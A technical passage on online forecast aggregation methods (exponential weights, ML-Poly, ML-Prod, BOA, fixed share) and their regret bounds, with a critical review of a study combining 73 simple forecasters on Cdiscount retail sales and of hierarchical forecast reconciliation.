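$$L_{\text{ensemble}} - L_{\text{best}} \le \frac{\ln J}{\eta} + \frac{\eta M^2 T}{8}$$

A small η makes the first term large, because the ensemble is slow to find the best forecaster. A large η makes the second term large, because the ensemble reacts too strongly to single rounds. The two terms balance at $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln J/T}/M$. Dividing by *T* then gives the average excess loss per round:

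$$\frac{L_{\text{ensemble}} - L_{\text{best}}}{T} \le M\sqrt{\frac{\ln J}{2T}}$$

For 73 forecasters and 52 weeks, the right-hand side is about 0.20*M*. If weekly sales and all forecasts lie between 0 and 1,000 units, the ensemble's average absolute error is guaranteed to be at most 203 units higher than the best forecaster's. This is a weak guarantee after a year of data, and reducing the gap to 50 units would take about 17 years of weekly data. Even with only three forecasters, the guarantee after one year is still 0.10*M*.

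Squared error allows a different guarantee, in which total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the series runs. The results in *Long-Term Online Smoothing Prediction Using Expert Advice* (Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev, 2017) imply a limit of 2*M* ln *J* for an ordinary weighted average, where *M* is now the largest possible squared error. Vovk's more complicated formula for combining the forecasts cuts this limit to a quarter. Over 52 weeks with 73 forecasters, the two limits come to 0.165*M* and 0.041*M* per week. Even the smaller limit is loose, because if the best forecaster's root mean squared error were 10 percent of the range of sales, the ensemble's could still be about 23 percent.

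These figures describe the worst possible series, and real series are rarely as difficult. The theory guarantees that the method cannot fail badly over a long period, but experiments are needed to show whether it beats equal weights on one year of sales.

### Three methods that set their own learning rates

The best η in the proof depends on *M* and *T*, which a forecaster seldom knows in advance. Three later methods calculate a separate learning rate for each base forecaster from its record so far. All three use the excess loss

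$$r_{j,t} = \sum_k w_{k,t}\,\ell_{k,t} - \ell_{j,t}$$

which is positive when forecaster *j* has a smaller loss than the weighted average of the pool.

Gaillard, Stoltz and van Erven (2014), in *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses*, introduced two of them, ML-Prod and ML-Poly ("ML" stands for multiple learning rates). With fixed learning rates, ML-Prod stores a number $W_j$ for each forecaster, starting at 1/*J*, and updates it by multiplication:

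$$W_{j,t} = W_{j,t-1}\,(1+\eta_j r_{j,t})$$

The weight in the combination is proportional to $\eta_j W_j$. This choice makes the gains and losses in the stored numbers cancel, so their sum stays at 1 and none of them can exceed 1. Since ln(1 + *x*) is at least *x* − *x*² for *x* above −1/2, it follows that

$$\sum_t r_{j,t} \le \frac{\ln J}{\eta_j} + \eta_j \sum_t r_{j,t}^2$$

for learning rates of at most 1/2 and losses between 0 and 1. The left side is essentially the regret against forecaster *j*. The last term depends on how far that forecaster's losses were from the pool's average, not on the largest loss that could have occurred. The ensemble can therefore keep up easily with a forecaster that behaves much like the rest of the pool, which is the usual situation with many copies of SES.

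The adaptive version of ML-Prod lowers a forecaster's learning rate as its squared excess losses add up:

$$\eta_{j,t} = \min\left\{\frac{1}{2},\ \sqrt{\frac{\ln J}{1+\sum_{s\le t} r_{j,s}^2}}\right\}$$

When the rate changes, the method also raises the stored number to the power $\eta_{j,t}/\eta_{j,t-1}$ to keep it consistent with the new rate.

ML-Poly stores the cumulative excess loss $R_j$, the sum of all the $r_{j,t}$ so far. The weight is proportional to $\eta_j R_j$ if $R_j$ is positive and zero otherwise, with $\eta_j = 1/(1+\sum r_{j,s}^2)$. A forecaster that has done worse than the pool's weighted average therefore gets no weight, but the method keeps updating $R_j$, so the forecaster can regain weight later.

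Bernstein Online Aggregation (BOA) comes from Wintenberger (2014), in *Optimal learning with Bernstein Online Aggregation*. It keeps the exponential form but adds a small penalty to each loss. The stored total grows each round by

$$-r_{j,t} + \eta_j r_{j,t}^2$$

and the weight is proportional to $\eta_j$ times the exponential of minus $\eta_j$ times that total. Because of the square, a forecaster pays for being far from the pool's average in either direction. This steadies the weights when a member alternates between very good and very bad rounds.

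*Hierarchical robust aggregation of sales forecasts at aggregated levels in e-commerce* (Huard, Garnier and Stoltz, 2020) adapts all three methods to a retailer's sales, where the size of the errors differs enormously between product groups and is unknown beforehand. The adapted versions replace the known limit with the largest loss or excess loss seen so far. Each method stores three main numbers per forecaster: this running maximum, a sum of squares, and $R_j$, $W_j$ or the penalised total. For 73 forecasters, that makes 219 numbers per series, and the update needs no past data.

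Their printed formulas for BOA use each forecaster's raw loss instead of its excess loss. If two forecasters had constant losses of 1 and 2, the printed formulas would always give them weights of two thirds and one third, whereas Wintenberger's original formulas would keep moving weight towards the better forecaster.

Suppose SES, Holt and the damped trend had losses of 4, 1 and 1 in the first round and 2, 3 and 2 in the second, so that the totals are again 6, 4 and 3. The table compares the methods on these losses. It uses Huard and colleagues' formulas for ML-Poly and ML-Prod, with all stored weights starting at 1, and Pfitzner and colleagues' formulas for BOA.

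| Method | SES | Holt | Damped trend | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, η = 0.5 | 0.122 | 0.331 | 0.547 | 19.55 |
| ML-Poly | 0 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 20.09 |
| ML-Prod | 0.087 | 0.340 | 0.573 | 19.76 |
| BOA | 0.082 | 0.315 | 0.603 | 19.74 |

ML-Poly shifts the weights most sharply. In the first round, the loss for SES is two units above the average of 2, so SES gets no weight. In the second round, SES does half a unit better than the remaining mixture, which is not enough for it to regain any weight.

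The newer methods' guarantees are sometimes looser than that of exponential weights. For 73 forecasters whose excess losses are typically a tenth of the loss range, the published limits on average regret after 52 rounds are 0.45 of the range for ML-Poly and 0.85 for ML-Prod, against 0.20 for exponential weights with the ideal η. After 10,000 rounds, ML-Prod's limit is 0.012, slightly below the 0.015 of exponential weights, but ML-Poly's is still higher, at 0.027. The newer methods' main practical advantage is that they need no tuning. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) notes that the limit for adaptive ML-Prod still contains a factor that can grow, though only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the series' length.

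### Aiming at the best mixture

The guarantees so far compare the ensemble with the best single forecaster, but a fixed mixture is often better than any of its members. Suppose the actual value is 100 every month, and two forecasters always predict 90 and 112. Their squared errors are 100 and 144, so exponential weighting gradually shifts all the weight to the first forecaster, and the ensemble's prediction ends up 10 too low. A mixture with weights of about 0.545 on the first and 0.455 on the second would predict 100.

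The gradient trick makes the same methods look for such a mixture. It leaves the weight formulas alone and changes the loss. Under squared error, forecaster *j*'s loss becomes

$$2(\hat{y}_t - y_t)\,\hat{y}_{j,t}$$

where $\hat{y}_t$ is the combined forecast. If that forecast was too high, the forecasters with the highest forecasts get the largest losses, and if it was too low, they get the smallest. With equal weights in the example, the combined forecast is 101, which is 1 too high. The new losses are 180 and 224, so weight moves to the lower forecaster. Once the combination reaches 100, both losses are zero and the weights stop moving. Under absolute error, the multiplier $2(\hat{y}_t - y_t)$ becomes +1 when the combined forecast is too high and −1 when it is too low.

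The trick works because a convex function never lies below its tangent, so the ensemble's actual regret against any fixed convex mixture is no larger than its regret under the new losses. The new losses are linear in the weights, so no mixture does better than the best single forecaster, and the earlier guarantees apply.

The guarantee is looser when the ensemble is compared with a stronger benchmark, the best fixed mixture of forecasters. Pfitzner and colleagues give a limit of $M\sqrt{2\ln J/T}$ on the average regret against this mixture, where *M* is now the largest absolute value of the new loss. With absolute error and sales between 0 and 1,000, *M* is still 1,000, and the limit for 73 forecasters and 52 weeks doubles to 406 units.

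The trick can help a great deal in practice. Pfitzner and colleagues combined 11 temperature forecasts for 33 French weather stations from March 2020 to September 2023. The table gives the root mean squared error in degrees Celsius.

| Method | Ordinary loss | With the gradient trick |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| BOA | 1.26 | 1.24 |
| ML-Poly | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| ML-Prod | 1.31 | 1.25 |

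Equal weights had an error of 1.41. The best single forecast, chosen in hindsight for each station and lead time, had 1.37, and the best fixed convex mixture had 1.23. The trick improved ML-Poly from slightly worse than the best single forecast to nearly as good as the best mixture. Without the trick, exponential weights beat both ML-Poly and ML-Prod, although those two have more refined guarantees, and the researchers concluded that one has to test the methods on the data at hand. With the trick, the four methods had similar errors, and almost none of the differences were statistically significant.

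These forecasts came from physical weather models and statistical corrections of them, so they differed much more than copies of exponential smoothing do. The series were also long, with more than three years of daily values.

### Electricity demand in France

Gaillard and Goude, in *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating experts*, asked what kind of forecaster is worth adding to a pool. They predicted French electricity consumption for the utility EDF, with a forecast every day at noon for each of the next 48 half-hours. The training period ran from January 2008 to August 2011, and the test covered 244 days from September 2011 to June 2012. They left out public holidays and the days next to them.

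They started with three quite different models. One fitted smooth curves to the effects of temperature and other variables, one related whole daily load curves to each other by regression, and the third looked for similar patterns in past consumption. The best of the three had a root mean squared error of 744 megawatts (MW). Exponential weights with the gradient trick reduced that to 624 MW and ML-Poly to 626 MW, both about 16 percent lower. The best fixed convex mixture in hindsight had a slightly higher error of 629 MW, which is possible because the two methods' weights changed over time, but differences of less than about 10 MW were within the noise.

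Gaillard and Goude then built 130 more forecasters from the same three models. None was significantly more accurate than the best original.

| Pool | Forecasters | ML-Poly | Best fixed convex mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 3 | 626 MW | 629 MW |
| With models refitted to random samples of days | 63 | 612 MW | 601 MW |
| With models specialised in certain temperatures | 27 | 602 MW | 604 MW |
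| With one model that splits slow from fast changes | 4 | 605 MW | 596 MW |
| With models trained to offset another's errors | 48 | 588 MW | 543 MW |
| All of them | 133 | 565 MW | 521 MW |

Adding one model of a different design improved ML-Poly's accuracy at least as much as adding 60 refitted copies of the old ones. The largest gain came from models trained to offset the errors of existing forecasters. Such models can improve a mixture even if their own forecasts are poor. For example, if an existing forecaster predicted 90 and the actual value was 100, the new model might be trained to predict 110, so that the two average 100.

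The gap between the last two columns also widens as the pool grows. With three forecasters, ML-Poly's error matched that of the best fixed mixture, but with 133 it was 44 MW higher. Adding forecasters makes a better mixture possible but harder to find. Gaillard and Goude estimated that a well-chosen subset of forecasters could have brought ML-Poly's error below about 545 MW, but they chose that subset by its results on the test period.

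The weights became useful quickly, and over the first two months the ensembles did almost as well as the hindsight benchmarks. But two months of half-hourly data contain nearly 3,000 observations, about as many as 56 years of weekly sales, although neighbouring half-hours are far from independent. Gaillard and Goude contrast their study with one by Aiolfi and colleagues, whose series were too short for any of the rules to learn the weights, so equal weights did best. The forecast combination puzzle therefore affects online methods too.

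### Errors that arrive late

The loss on a six-week-ahead forecast can't be calculated until six weeks later, and the ensemble has to issue more forecasts in the meantime. Huard and colleagues use the simplest remedy and apply the latest available weights to the new forecasts. They wrote that the guarantees should still hold but did not prove it.

One remedy with a proven guarantee is to run *h* separate copies of the aggregation method when forecasting *h* periods ahead. For six weeks ahead, the first copy handles weeks 1, 7, 13 and so on, the second handles weeks 2, 8, 14, and each receives its loss before its next turn. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013) credits Weinberger and Ordentlich with the first analysis of such delays. Each copy runs for only *T*/*h* rounds, so the guaranteed bound for exponential weights grows by a factor of √*h*. With 73 forecasters, 52 weeks and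 a horizon of six weeks, it rises from 0.20*M* to 0.50*M*.

Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev prove in *Aggregating Strategies for Long-term Forecasting* (2018) that this scheme is optimal in the worst case, but they consider it far from optimal in practice because each copy uses only 1/*h* of the data. With a year of weekly sales and *h* = 6, a copy would learn from eight or nine observations. They propose a single method that learns from every observation. Its regret bound grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the bound for the separate copies stays constant for losses such as squared error.

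Delays are a particular problem for ML-Prod because its proof requires each update to apply to the weights that produced the forecast, and other updates have changed those weights by the time a late loss arrives. Qiu, Esposito and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* by setting aside a share of the old weights for every forecast whose outcome is still unknown. When the loss arrives, the method updates that share and returns it to the common pool. For convex losses, the regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T+D}$, where *D* is the sum of all the delays. With a fixed horizon, this is about the same rate as for separate copies, but the method uses all the data to update one set of weights.

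### What reweighting cannot repair

A small regret means only that the ensemble performs nearly as well as the best forecaster or mixture in the pool. If sales grow by two units a month and the pool contains only copies of SES, every forecast is too low. Convex weights cannot produce a forecast above the highest one, so these methods can at best approach the copy with the shortest lag. Adding a copy of Holt's method would help more than any improvement in the weights.

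Pfitzner and colleagues dealt with this limit by adding forecasts that were deliberately low or high, such as a temperature so low that a weather model gave only a 10 percent chance of a lower one. The actual temperature then nearly always lay between the lowest and highest forecasts.

Gaillard and Goude also tried ridge regression, which does not restrict the weights to be convex. It fits them to past data with a penalty for moving far from equal weights, and it allows negative ones. With all 133 forecasters, its error was 557 MW, slightly better than ML-Poly's 565 MW. With only the original three, its error was 638 MW, worse than ML-Poly's 626 MW. Its forecasts can also fall outside the range of the individual forecasts, which is risky when the fitted weights are wrong.

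Even when the pool contains an accurate forecaster, the weights may shift toward it too slowly. For about ten days one December in Chamonix, in the French Alps, only two of the deliberately low forecasts were close to the actual temperatures. Their weights stayed near zero throughout because they had accumulated large losses on ordinary days. Using only the last 500 days of losses made the weights change faster, but still not fast enough for this episode. Shorter windows generally raised the average error.

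Suppose one forecaster's total loss is 20 units lower than another's, and conditions then change so that the other's loss is 2 units lower each week. Under the exponential formula, their weights take ten weeks to become equal, whatever the learning rate.

The fixed share method, which Herbster and Warmuth introduced, shortens this wait. After each exponential update, it mixes in a small equal share for everyone:

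$$w_j \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,w_j + \frac{\lambda}{J}$$

With two forecasters and λ = 0.05, neither weight can fall below 0.025. If η is 0.5, the improving forecaster in the example gets the larger weight after about four weeks instead of ten. The drawback is that forecasters that should get no weight always keep some. On the French electricity data with three models, fixed share did no better than ordinary exponential weights (625 MW against 624 MW), which suggests that the best mixture did not often change abruptly.

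### Switching between whole models

A forecaster can use one model at a time instead of adjusting weights, and switch when another looks better. The simplest version follows whichever model has the lowest total loss so far, which is what exponential weights do when η is very large. This rule can fail badly. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.5 in the first round and model B has a loss of 0. In every later round, the current leader has a loss of 1 and the other model has a loss of 0. The leader then changes every round, so the rule has a loss of 1 in each round after the first. Each model's total loss is about half the rule's, and so is the equal-weight average of the two models' losses.

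In *Model Monitoring and Dynamic Model Selection in Travel Time-series Forecasting*, Candela, Michiardi and colleagues (2020) switched between forecasting methods based on predicted errors instead of past ones. They trained a second model on many series to predict each method's sMAPE from the series and the method's forecasts, then chose the method with the lowest predicted sMAPE. Because this needs no new observations, it avoids the delay in updating weights at long horizons. But it needs many similar series to learn from, whereas online aggregation can work with a single series.

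The candidates were SES, Holt's method, the damped trend, Theta, Comb and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The data included daily prices for about 15,000 flight routes and 3,200 hotel series. The researchers trained on three quarters of the series and tested on the rest. For hotel prices over 180 days, the usual check on a held-out final stretch of each series estimated an average sMAPE of 105 percent for Holt's method. The actual figure was 32.5 percent. One of the error-predicting models estimated 29.9 percent and ranked the six methods almost correctly.

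Better estimates did not necessarily lead to much better forecasts. The held-out check ranked SES first and the error-predicting model ranked the damped trend first, but the actual sMAPEs of these two methods were 24.6 and 24.4 percent. On flight prices over 90 days, the five smoothing methods had average errors between 17.4 and 17.9 percent. Choosing a method separately for each series could reduce error by more than these averages suggest. On the 359 weekly series of the M4 competition, repeated selection had a lower average error than keeping any one of the six methods throughout.

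Candela and colleagues did not test their method against exponential weights or the methods derived from them. The closest comparison was with ADE, an ensemble that also predicts its members' errors and uses up to 40 models. On two weekly M4 series, selection among the six candidates did worse than ADE, and selection among ten did about as well. Two series are too few to show whether switching or weighting is better.

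## Seventy-three simple forecasters combined on retail sales

The French online retailer Cdiscount gave Huard and colleagues the daily sales of 620,749 products from July 2014 to December 2017. They added these up into weekly sales in euros over 182 weeks, then tested how well ML-Poly, ML-Prod and BOA forecast the weekly totals by combining 73 very simple methods.

The forecasts are for groups of products, not single products. Cdiscount sorts its products into a hierarchy. Children's guitars, for example, belong to children's musical instruments, which belong to toys. There are 53 families such as toys, 570 subfamilies, and 3,004 "subsubfamilies" such as guitars. Adding total sales gives 3,628 series, or nodes.

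The nodes differ greatly in size. Total sales averaged 30.5 million euros a week. The average subsubfamily sold about 10,000 euros a week, but the median weekly figure was 18 euros. At this level, 45 percent of the weekly figures were zero, and 133 subsubfamilies sold nothing in the whole period. The data did not include stock levels, so a zero could mean that nobody wanted the products or that Cdiscount had run out of them.

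### Building the pool

The pool consists of SES and Holt's method with a grid of settings, plus three trivial rules.

| Base forecaster | Settings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| SES | 7 values of α, 2 treatments of seasonality | 14 |
| Holt's method | 7 values of α, 4 values of β, 2 treatments of seasonality | 56 |
| Trivial rules | Zero, current sales, sales a year earlier | 3 |

The values of α are 1/64, 1/32, 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, and those of β are 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. For SES, the α values are close enough together that, under Muth's model, at least one gives a mean squared error within about 7 percent of the lowest possible, and within 3 percent unless the ideal α lies between 1/2 and 1.

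Both treatments of seasonality use sales from a year earlier. The additive version smooths the difference between each week's sales and those 52 weeks before, then adds the result to last year's sales for the target week. The multiplicative version divides each week's sales by that week's share of annual sales a year earlier, which gives an estimate of annual sales. It then smooths these estimates and multiplies the result by last year's share for the target week.

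Suppose a group had sales of 1 million euros last year, with 10,000 in the week matching the current one and 20,000 in the week matching the target. This week it sold 12,000. With α = 1, the additive SES forecast is 20,000 + (12,000 − 10,000) = 22,000. The multiplicative version estimates annual sales at 12,000/0.01 = 1.2 million and forecasts 2 percent of that, or 24,000. The multiplicative formula divides by zero if the group sold nothing in last year's week matching the current one, and Huard and colleagues give no rule for that case.

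The forecasters react very differently to new data. The main test left six full weeks between the latest known week and the target week, so the horizon *h* is 7. At this horizon, Holt's method with α = 1 and β = 1/2 changes its forecast by 4.5 times the latest error, while the slowest version changes it by about 2 percent of the error. The pool has no damped-trend method, but mixing SES with Holt's method also shrinks the trend.

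The pool is less varied than its size suggests, because 71 of the 73 forecasts depend on last year's sales in the target week. If a one-off promotion doubled sales in that week, nearly every forecast will repeat the jump. A convex combination can then avoid the jump only by putting more weight on the other two forecasts, which are current sales and zero.

### Six weeks ahead

The training period was the first 130 weeks, up to the end of 2016, and the test year was 2017. Some forecasters need about 80 weeks of history before they can start, so the errors available for comparing all 73 come almost entirely from 2016.

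Huard and colleagues compared ML-Poly with three ways of picking forecasters from the pool. The first picks, for each node, the forecaster with the smallest error in the training period. The other two rely on the 2017 results, so a retailer could not use them in practice. One picks the single forecaster that did best when applied to every node, and the other picks the best forecaster for each node. The table gives average errors, in thousands of euros, for forecasts six weeks ahead.

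| Method | Usable in practice | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each node on past data | Yes | 8.39 | 125.68 |
| ML-Poly | Yes | 7.97 | 120.39 |
| Best single forecaster, in hindsight | No | 8.30 | 119.24 |
| Best for each node, in hindsight | No | 6.79 | 115.59 |

ML-Poly's absolute error was 5.1 percent lower than that of selection based on past data. The researchers repeated the comparison for forecasts one and four weeks ahead, and for average sales over one, two and four weeks. Across these nine cases and both error measures, the improvement ranged from 3.6 to 7.1 percent.

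ML-Poly also beat the best single forecaster on absolute error in all nine cases, by 2.0 to 4.5 percent, but lost on RMSE in all nine, by 0.5 to 5.3 percent. Updating the weights with squared errors instead of absolute errors made little difference, as ML-Poly then won on RMSE in only one case, by 0.2 percent.

For forecasts six weeks ahead, ML-Poly closed about a quarter of the gap in absolute error between selecting a forecaster on past data and choosing the best one for each node in hindsight. For forecasts one week ahead, where the errors reach the algorithm much sooner, it closed 43 percent. No method without hindsight could be expected to close the whole gap, because the smallest of 73 average errors over a single year is partly luck. The hindsight figure would look good even if all the forecasters were equally accurate.

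Selecting forecasters on past data did surprisingly badly. In 17 of the 18 comparisons, it did worse than one fixed forecaster applied to all 3,628 nodes. Huard and colleagues think sales patterns probably changed too much between the training and test periods. Chance could also explain the result, because a year of errors from one noisy series is weak evidence of which of 73 similar forecasters is best.

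Taking the forecaster with the lowest error across all nodes in 2016 and testing it on 2017 could help separate the two explanations. Its selection would depend much less on chance because it would be based on thousands of series. If it also did well in 2017, the problem would be choosing a forecaster separately for each node. The study does not report this benchmark, which a retailer could have used and which might have been harder to beat.

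ML-Poly also had the advantage of adjusting its weights throughout 2017, whereas selection fixed the forecaster for each node at the end of 2016. Some of the 5 percent may therefore come from updating rather than combining. Comparing ML-Poly with a rule that picked the best forecaster again each week would have shown how much came from updating.

### Errors by level

To express the errors as percentages despite the zeros, the researchers added up the absolute errors across each level of the hierarchy every week, divided by that level's total sales, and averaged the results over the weeks. A group that sells 18 euros a week has almost no effect on this figure, even if its forecast is wrong by a factor of ten.

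| Level | Best on past data | ML-Poly | Best single, in hindsight | Best for each node, in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 12.5% | 11.7% | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| Families | 18.7% | 18.3% | 17.0% | 15.6% |
| Subfamilies | 23.5% | 22.2% | 22.1% | 18.5% |
| Subsubfamilies | 34.0% | 32.1% | 36.0% | 25.3% |
| Whole hierarchy | 22.2% | 21.1% | 21.7% | 17.7% |

Errors are smaller at higher levels of the hierarchy because fluctuations in different groups partly cancel. Every level adds up to the same total sales, so ML-Poly's 21.1 percent error for the whole hierarchy is the simple average of its errors at the four levels. Huard and colleagues care most about the subsubfamilies, where forecasts guide decisions about specific products, and consider the 32 percent error there comparable to typical retail errors.

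A single forecaster works well for families and total sales but badly for subsubfamilies, whose sales patterns vary more. This probably explains why ML-Poly did worse on RMSE, which depends heavily on the largest series. An error of 11.7 percent on total sales is about 3.6 million euros, and total sales alone account for roughly a quarter or more of the squared error over all 3,628 nodes.

### A few very large errors

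The 3,004 subsubfamilies and 52 test weeks give 156,208 errors for each method. Almost all are below 75,000 euros, and in that range ML-Poly and selection on past data perform almost identically. About half of ML-Poly's advantage comes from errors between 90,000 and 700,000 euros, and the other half from errors above 700,000 euros.

Fewer than about 40 errors, or about 0.03 percent of the total, exceeded 700,000 euros. ML-Poly's largest error was about 2 million euros, compared with 4 million for selection on past data and 5 million for the best single forecaster. Avoiding the largest errors is valuable to a retailer that has to pay for unsold stock.

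But an advantage that depends so much on a few dozen forecasts could easily be larger or smaller in another year. The nine cases can't rule this out, because they all use the same products and test year. The researchers prefer MAE to RMSE because they argue that extreme weeks need separate models and that ordinary weeks matter more to decision-makers, yet ML-Poly hardly improved the ordinary forecasts.

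### Weights that never settle

Huard and colleagues plotted ML-Poly's weights from the end of 2015 to the end of 2017 for total sales and six families, including toys, wine and gift cards. At any time, at least five or six forecasters had some weight, and usually 10 to 15 did. Some weights changed gradually and others abruptly. The weights stayed equal only in the "deals" family, which had no sales for the algorithm to learn from.

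The researchers take these weight changes as a sign that the ensemble responds to changing conditions. That is plausible, but many members are nearly identical, so moving weight from α = 1/32 to α = 1/64 hardly changes the combined forecast. Comparing ML-Poly with a version whose weights stayed fixed after 2016 would show whether the weight changes reduced the error.

### Making the forecasts add up

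ML-Poly forecasts each node separately, so its forecasts for the subfamilies of toys may not add up to its forecast for toys. Projection replaces the forecasts with the nearest set that adds up. In the Euclidean version, "nearest" means the smallest sum of squared changes.

Suppose the forecast for a family is 100 and the forecasts for its two subfamilies are 60 and 52, which add up to 112. Euclidean projection spreads the gap of 12 evenly over the three forecasts, raising the family forecast to 104 and lowering the subfamily forecasts to 56 and 48.

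This can never increase the total squared error. Let $\mathbf{y}$ be the list of actual sales, $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ the original forecasts and $\tilde{\mathbf{y}}$ the projected ones. The sets of numbers that add up correctly form a flat surface, which contains both the actual sales and the projected forecasts. The shortest path from the original forecasts to this surface meets it at a right angle, so Pythagoras's theorem gives

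$$\|\mathbf{y}-\hat{\mathbf{y}}\|^2 = \|\mathbf{y}-\tilde{\mathbf{y}}\|^2+\|\hat{\mathbf{y}}-\tilde{\mathbf{y}}\|^2$$

Projecting the forecasts reduces their squared error by exactly the squared distance they move. In *Online Hierarchical Forecasting for Power Consumption Data*, Brégère and Huard (2020) use this result to extend the guarantees of online aggregation to projected forecasts.

Absolute error has no such protection. In the example, suppose the subfamily forecasts were exactly right and only the family forecast was wrong.

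| | Family | Subfamily A | Subfamily B | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual sales | 112 | 60 | 52 | | |
| Original forecasts | 100 | 60 | 52 | 12 | 144 |
| Euclidean projection | 104 | 56 | 48 | 16 | 96 |
| Weighted projection | 110 | 59 | 51 | 4 | 6 |

Euclidean projection spreads one large error over several series. With *N* subfamilies instead of two, it multiplies the absolute error by 2*N*/(*N* + 1), which is nearly 2 when *N* is large, and reduces the squared error by only 1/(*N* + 1) of its value.

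On the Cdiscount data, Euclidean projection also lowered ML-Poly's RMSE, from 120.39 to 120.31, but raised its MAE from 7.97 to 8.80, which is worse than the 8.39 for selection without projection. By Pythagoras's theorem, this drop in RMSE means that projection moved the forecasts by about 4,400 euros in root mean square. It moves the forecasts for all subsubfamilies in a subfamily by the same number of euros, however much or little each one sells.

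The researchers also tried the projection with the smallest sum of absolute changes, which can put the whole correction on one series. It raised the MAE only to 8.07 and lowered the RMSE to 120.03. This projection is the better of the two for a retailer that needs consistent forecasts and cares about absolute error.

A weighted projection changes unreliable forecasts more than reliable ones. The last row of the table assumes that errors are independent and that the family's error variance is ten times each subfamily's, so the family forecast takes 10 of the 12 units of adjustment. *Optimal forecast reconciliation for hierarchical and grouped time series* extends this idea by using the full covariance matrix of the forecast errors. Panagiotelis, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2021) prove in *Forecast reconciliation* that projection improves accuracy for a class of distance-based error measures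 that includes ordinary squared error.

In *Learning Optimal Projection for Forecast Reconciliation of Hierarchical Time Series*, Tsiourvas, Sun and colleagues (2024) learn the projection from past data instead of fixing it in advance. *Robust optimal reconciliation for hierarchical time series forecasting with M-estimation* (2026) presents a method intended to make the projection less sensitive to irregular series. Weighting looks well suited to Cdiscount because it would leave the forecasts for the smallest groups almost unchanged, but Huard and colleagues tested only unweighted projections.

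### Sharing information between series

In the Cdiscount study, one node's forecast can influence another's only in the projection step. Brégère and Huard instead let the ensemble for each series use the forecasts for all the others. They predicted the electricity use of 1,545 British households, divided by region and consumption pattern into 129 overlapping groups. Each group had its own base model, which used weather and calendar data and was more elaborate than exponential smoothing. The table gives the squared error summed over all groups for two kinds of base model.

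| Method | Generalised additive models | Random forests |
|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 455.5 | 528.1 |
| Projection only | 450.7 | 500.8 |
| ML-Poly only | 397.9 | 470.9 |
| ML-Poly and projection | 396.0 | 468.1 |

Most of the improvement came from combining forecasts across groups. Projection alone helped the random forests more, apparently because their forecasts for different groups were less consistent before projection. These results suggest that a forecast for musical instruments, for example, might help predict guitar sales. The Cdiscount ensemble could not use forecasts from other groups in this way.

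The electricity study also supports the way Huard and colleagues handled late errors. Consumption data arrived a day late, and Brégère and Huard compared 48 separate ensembles, one for each half-hour of the day, with a single ensemble that used the latest available weights. The single ensemble was much more accurate.

### One algorithm fails

The choice of algorithm usually mattered little at Cdiscount. Huard and colleagues ran ML-Poly, ML-Prod and BOA with absolute and squared errors, and with and without the gradient trick. Without projection, ten of the twelve versions had an MAE between 7.93 and 8.26 for forecasts six weeks ahead, and BOA had the lowest. The researchers still used ML-Poly for their main tables because of what they call a personal preference, as one of them had helped design it.

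The gradient trick raised ML-Poly's MAE here from 7.97 to 8.05, although it had greatly improved ML-Poly on French temperatures. The trick targets the best mixture of forecasters, which is hard to learn from a year or two of weekly data.

The two remaining versions, both ML-Prod without the gradient trick, failed badly. The version using absolute errors had an MAE of 13.28, 58 percent above that of selection on past data, and an RMSE of 278. With the gradient trick, ML-Prod had an MAE of 7.94 on the same pool, so the forecasters did not cause the failure.

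The researchers do not explain the failure. Their modification of ML-Prod for errors of unknown size may have worked poorly with the plain losses. Their printed algorithm also starts all the stored weights at zero, and multiplicative updates would leave them there, so the program they ran must have been different. ML-Prod's guarantee is loose enough to allow such a result after one year.

### The missing comparisons

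The study supports combining forecasters over selecting one for each node. It does not show that the adaptive weights improve on equal weights, because none of its tables includes an equal-weight average. Given the forecast combination puzzle, this is the study's most important omission.

An equal-weight average of this pool might do poorly, though, because Holt's method would get 77 percent of the weight, and some of that would go to versions that magnify the latest error several times. The median of the 73 forecasts, or an average of a few well-spaced members, such as Comb, would be a fairer comparison for ML-Poly.

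Evidence from electricity forecasting suggests that combining versions of one design helps only sometimes. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (2021) reports ML-Poly's mean absolute errors, in megawatts, over 30 days with four families of models, each in seven versions.

| Pool | Best member, in hindsight | ML-Poly |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 14.3 | 14.4 |
| Linear | 11.2 | 11.4 |
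| Generalised additive | 12.7 | 11.7 |
| Neural network | 12.3 | 11.9 |
| All 28 models | 11.2 | 10.9 |

ML-Poly was slightly worse than the best member in two families and better in the other two. The full pool gave the lowest error, but it was only 3 percent lower than the best linear model's.

The Cdiscount study also lacks a machine-learning model trained on many series. Huard and colleagues argue that such models are hard to tune and maintain, but they did not measure how much accuracy a retailer would lose by avoiding them. Some evidence comes from an earlier Cdiscount project, *A multi-series framework for demand forecasts in E-commerce* (Garnier and Belletoile, 2019), which forecast sales of 99,305 single products six weeks ahead. Its main model learned from all the products together and used boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those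 before it.

The boosted trees had a price-weighted absolute error of 0.725, a third lower than the 1.09 for SES. An industry benchmark that forecast each product separately, using business knowledge, scored 0.758, so most of the gap between SES and the boosted trees did not depend on learning across products. Learning across products mattered most for new products. For those with ten weeks of history, the boosted trees' error was 24 percent lower than the benchmark's.

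Garnier and Belletoile tested one version of SES, apparently without seasonal adjustment, on 19 weeks that included Black Friday, Christmas and the winter sales. Their results therefore don't establish how well the 73-member ensemble would perform. On the middle group of products by sales volume, SES had a lower RMSE than the boosted trees (1.12 against 1.41), though its absolute error was higher.

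The ensemble would also be unable to forecast many single products, because most of its members need more than a year of past sales and Cdiscount sells many items only briefly. Huard and colleagues therefore suggest using the forecasts for a subsubfamily as an extra input to a machine-learning model that predicts sales of the products in it. They did not test this. *Scalable probabilistic forecasting in retail with gradient boosted trees* instead uses boosted trees to forecast the aggregated series, then divides the forecasts among the individual products.

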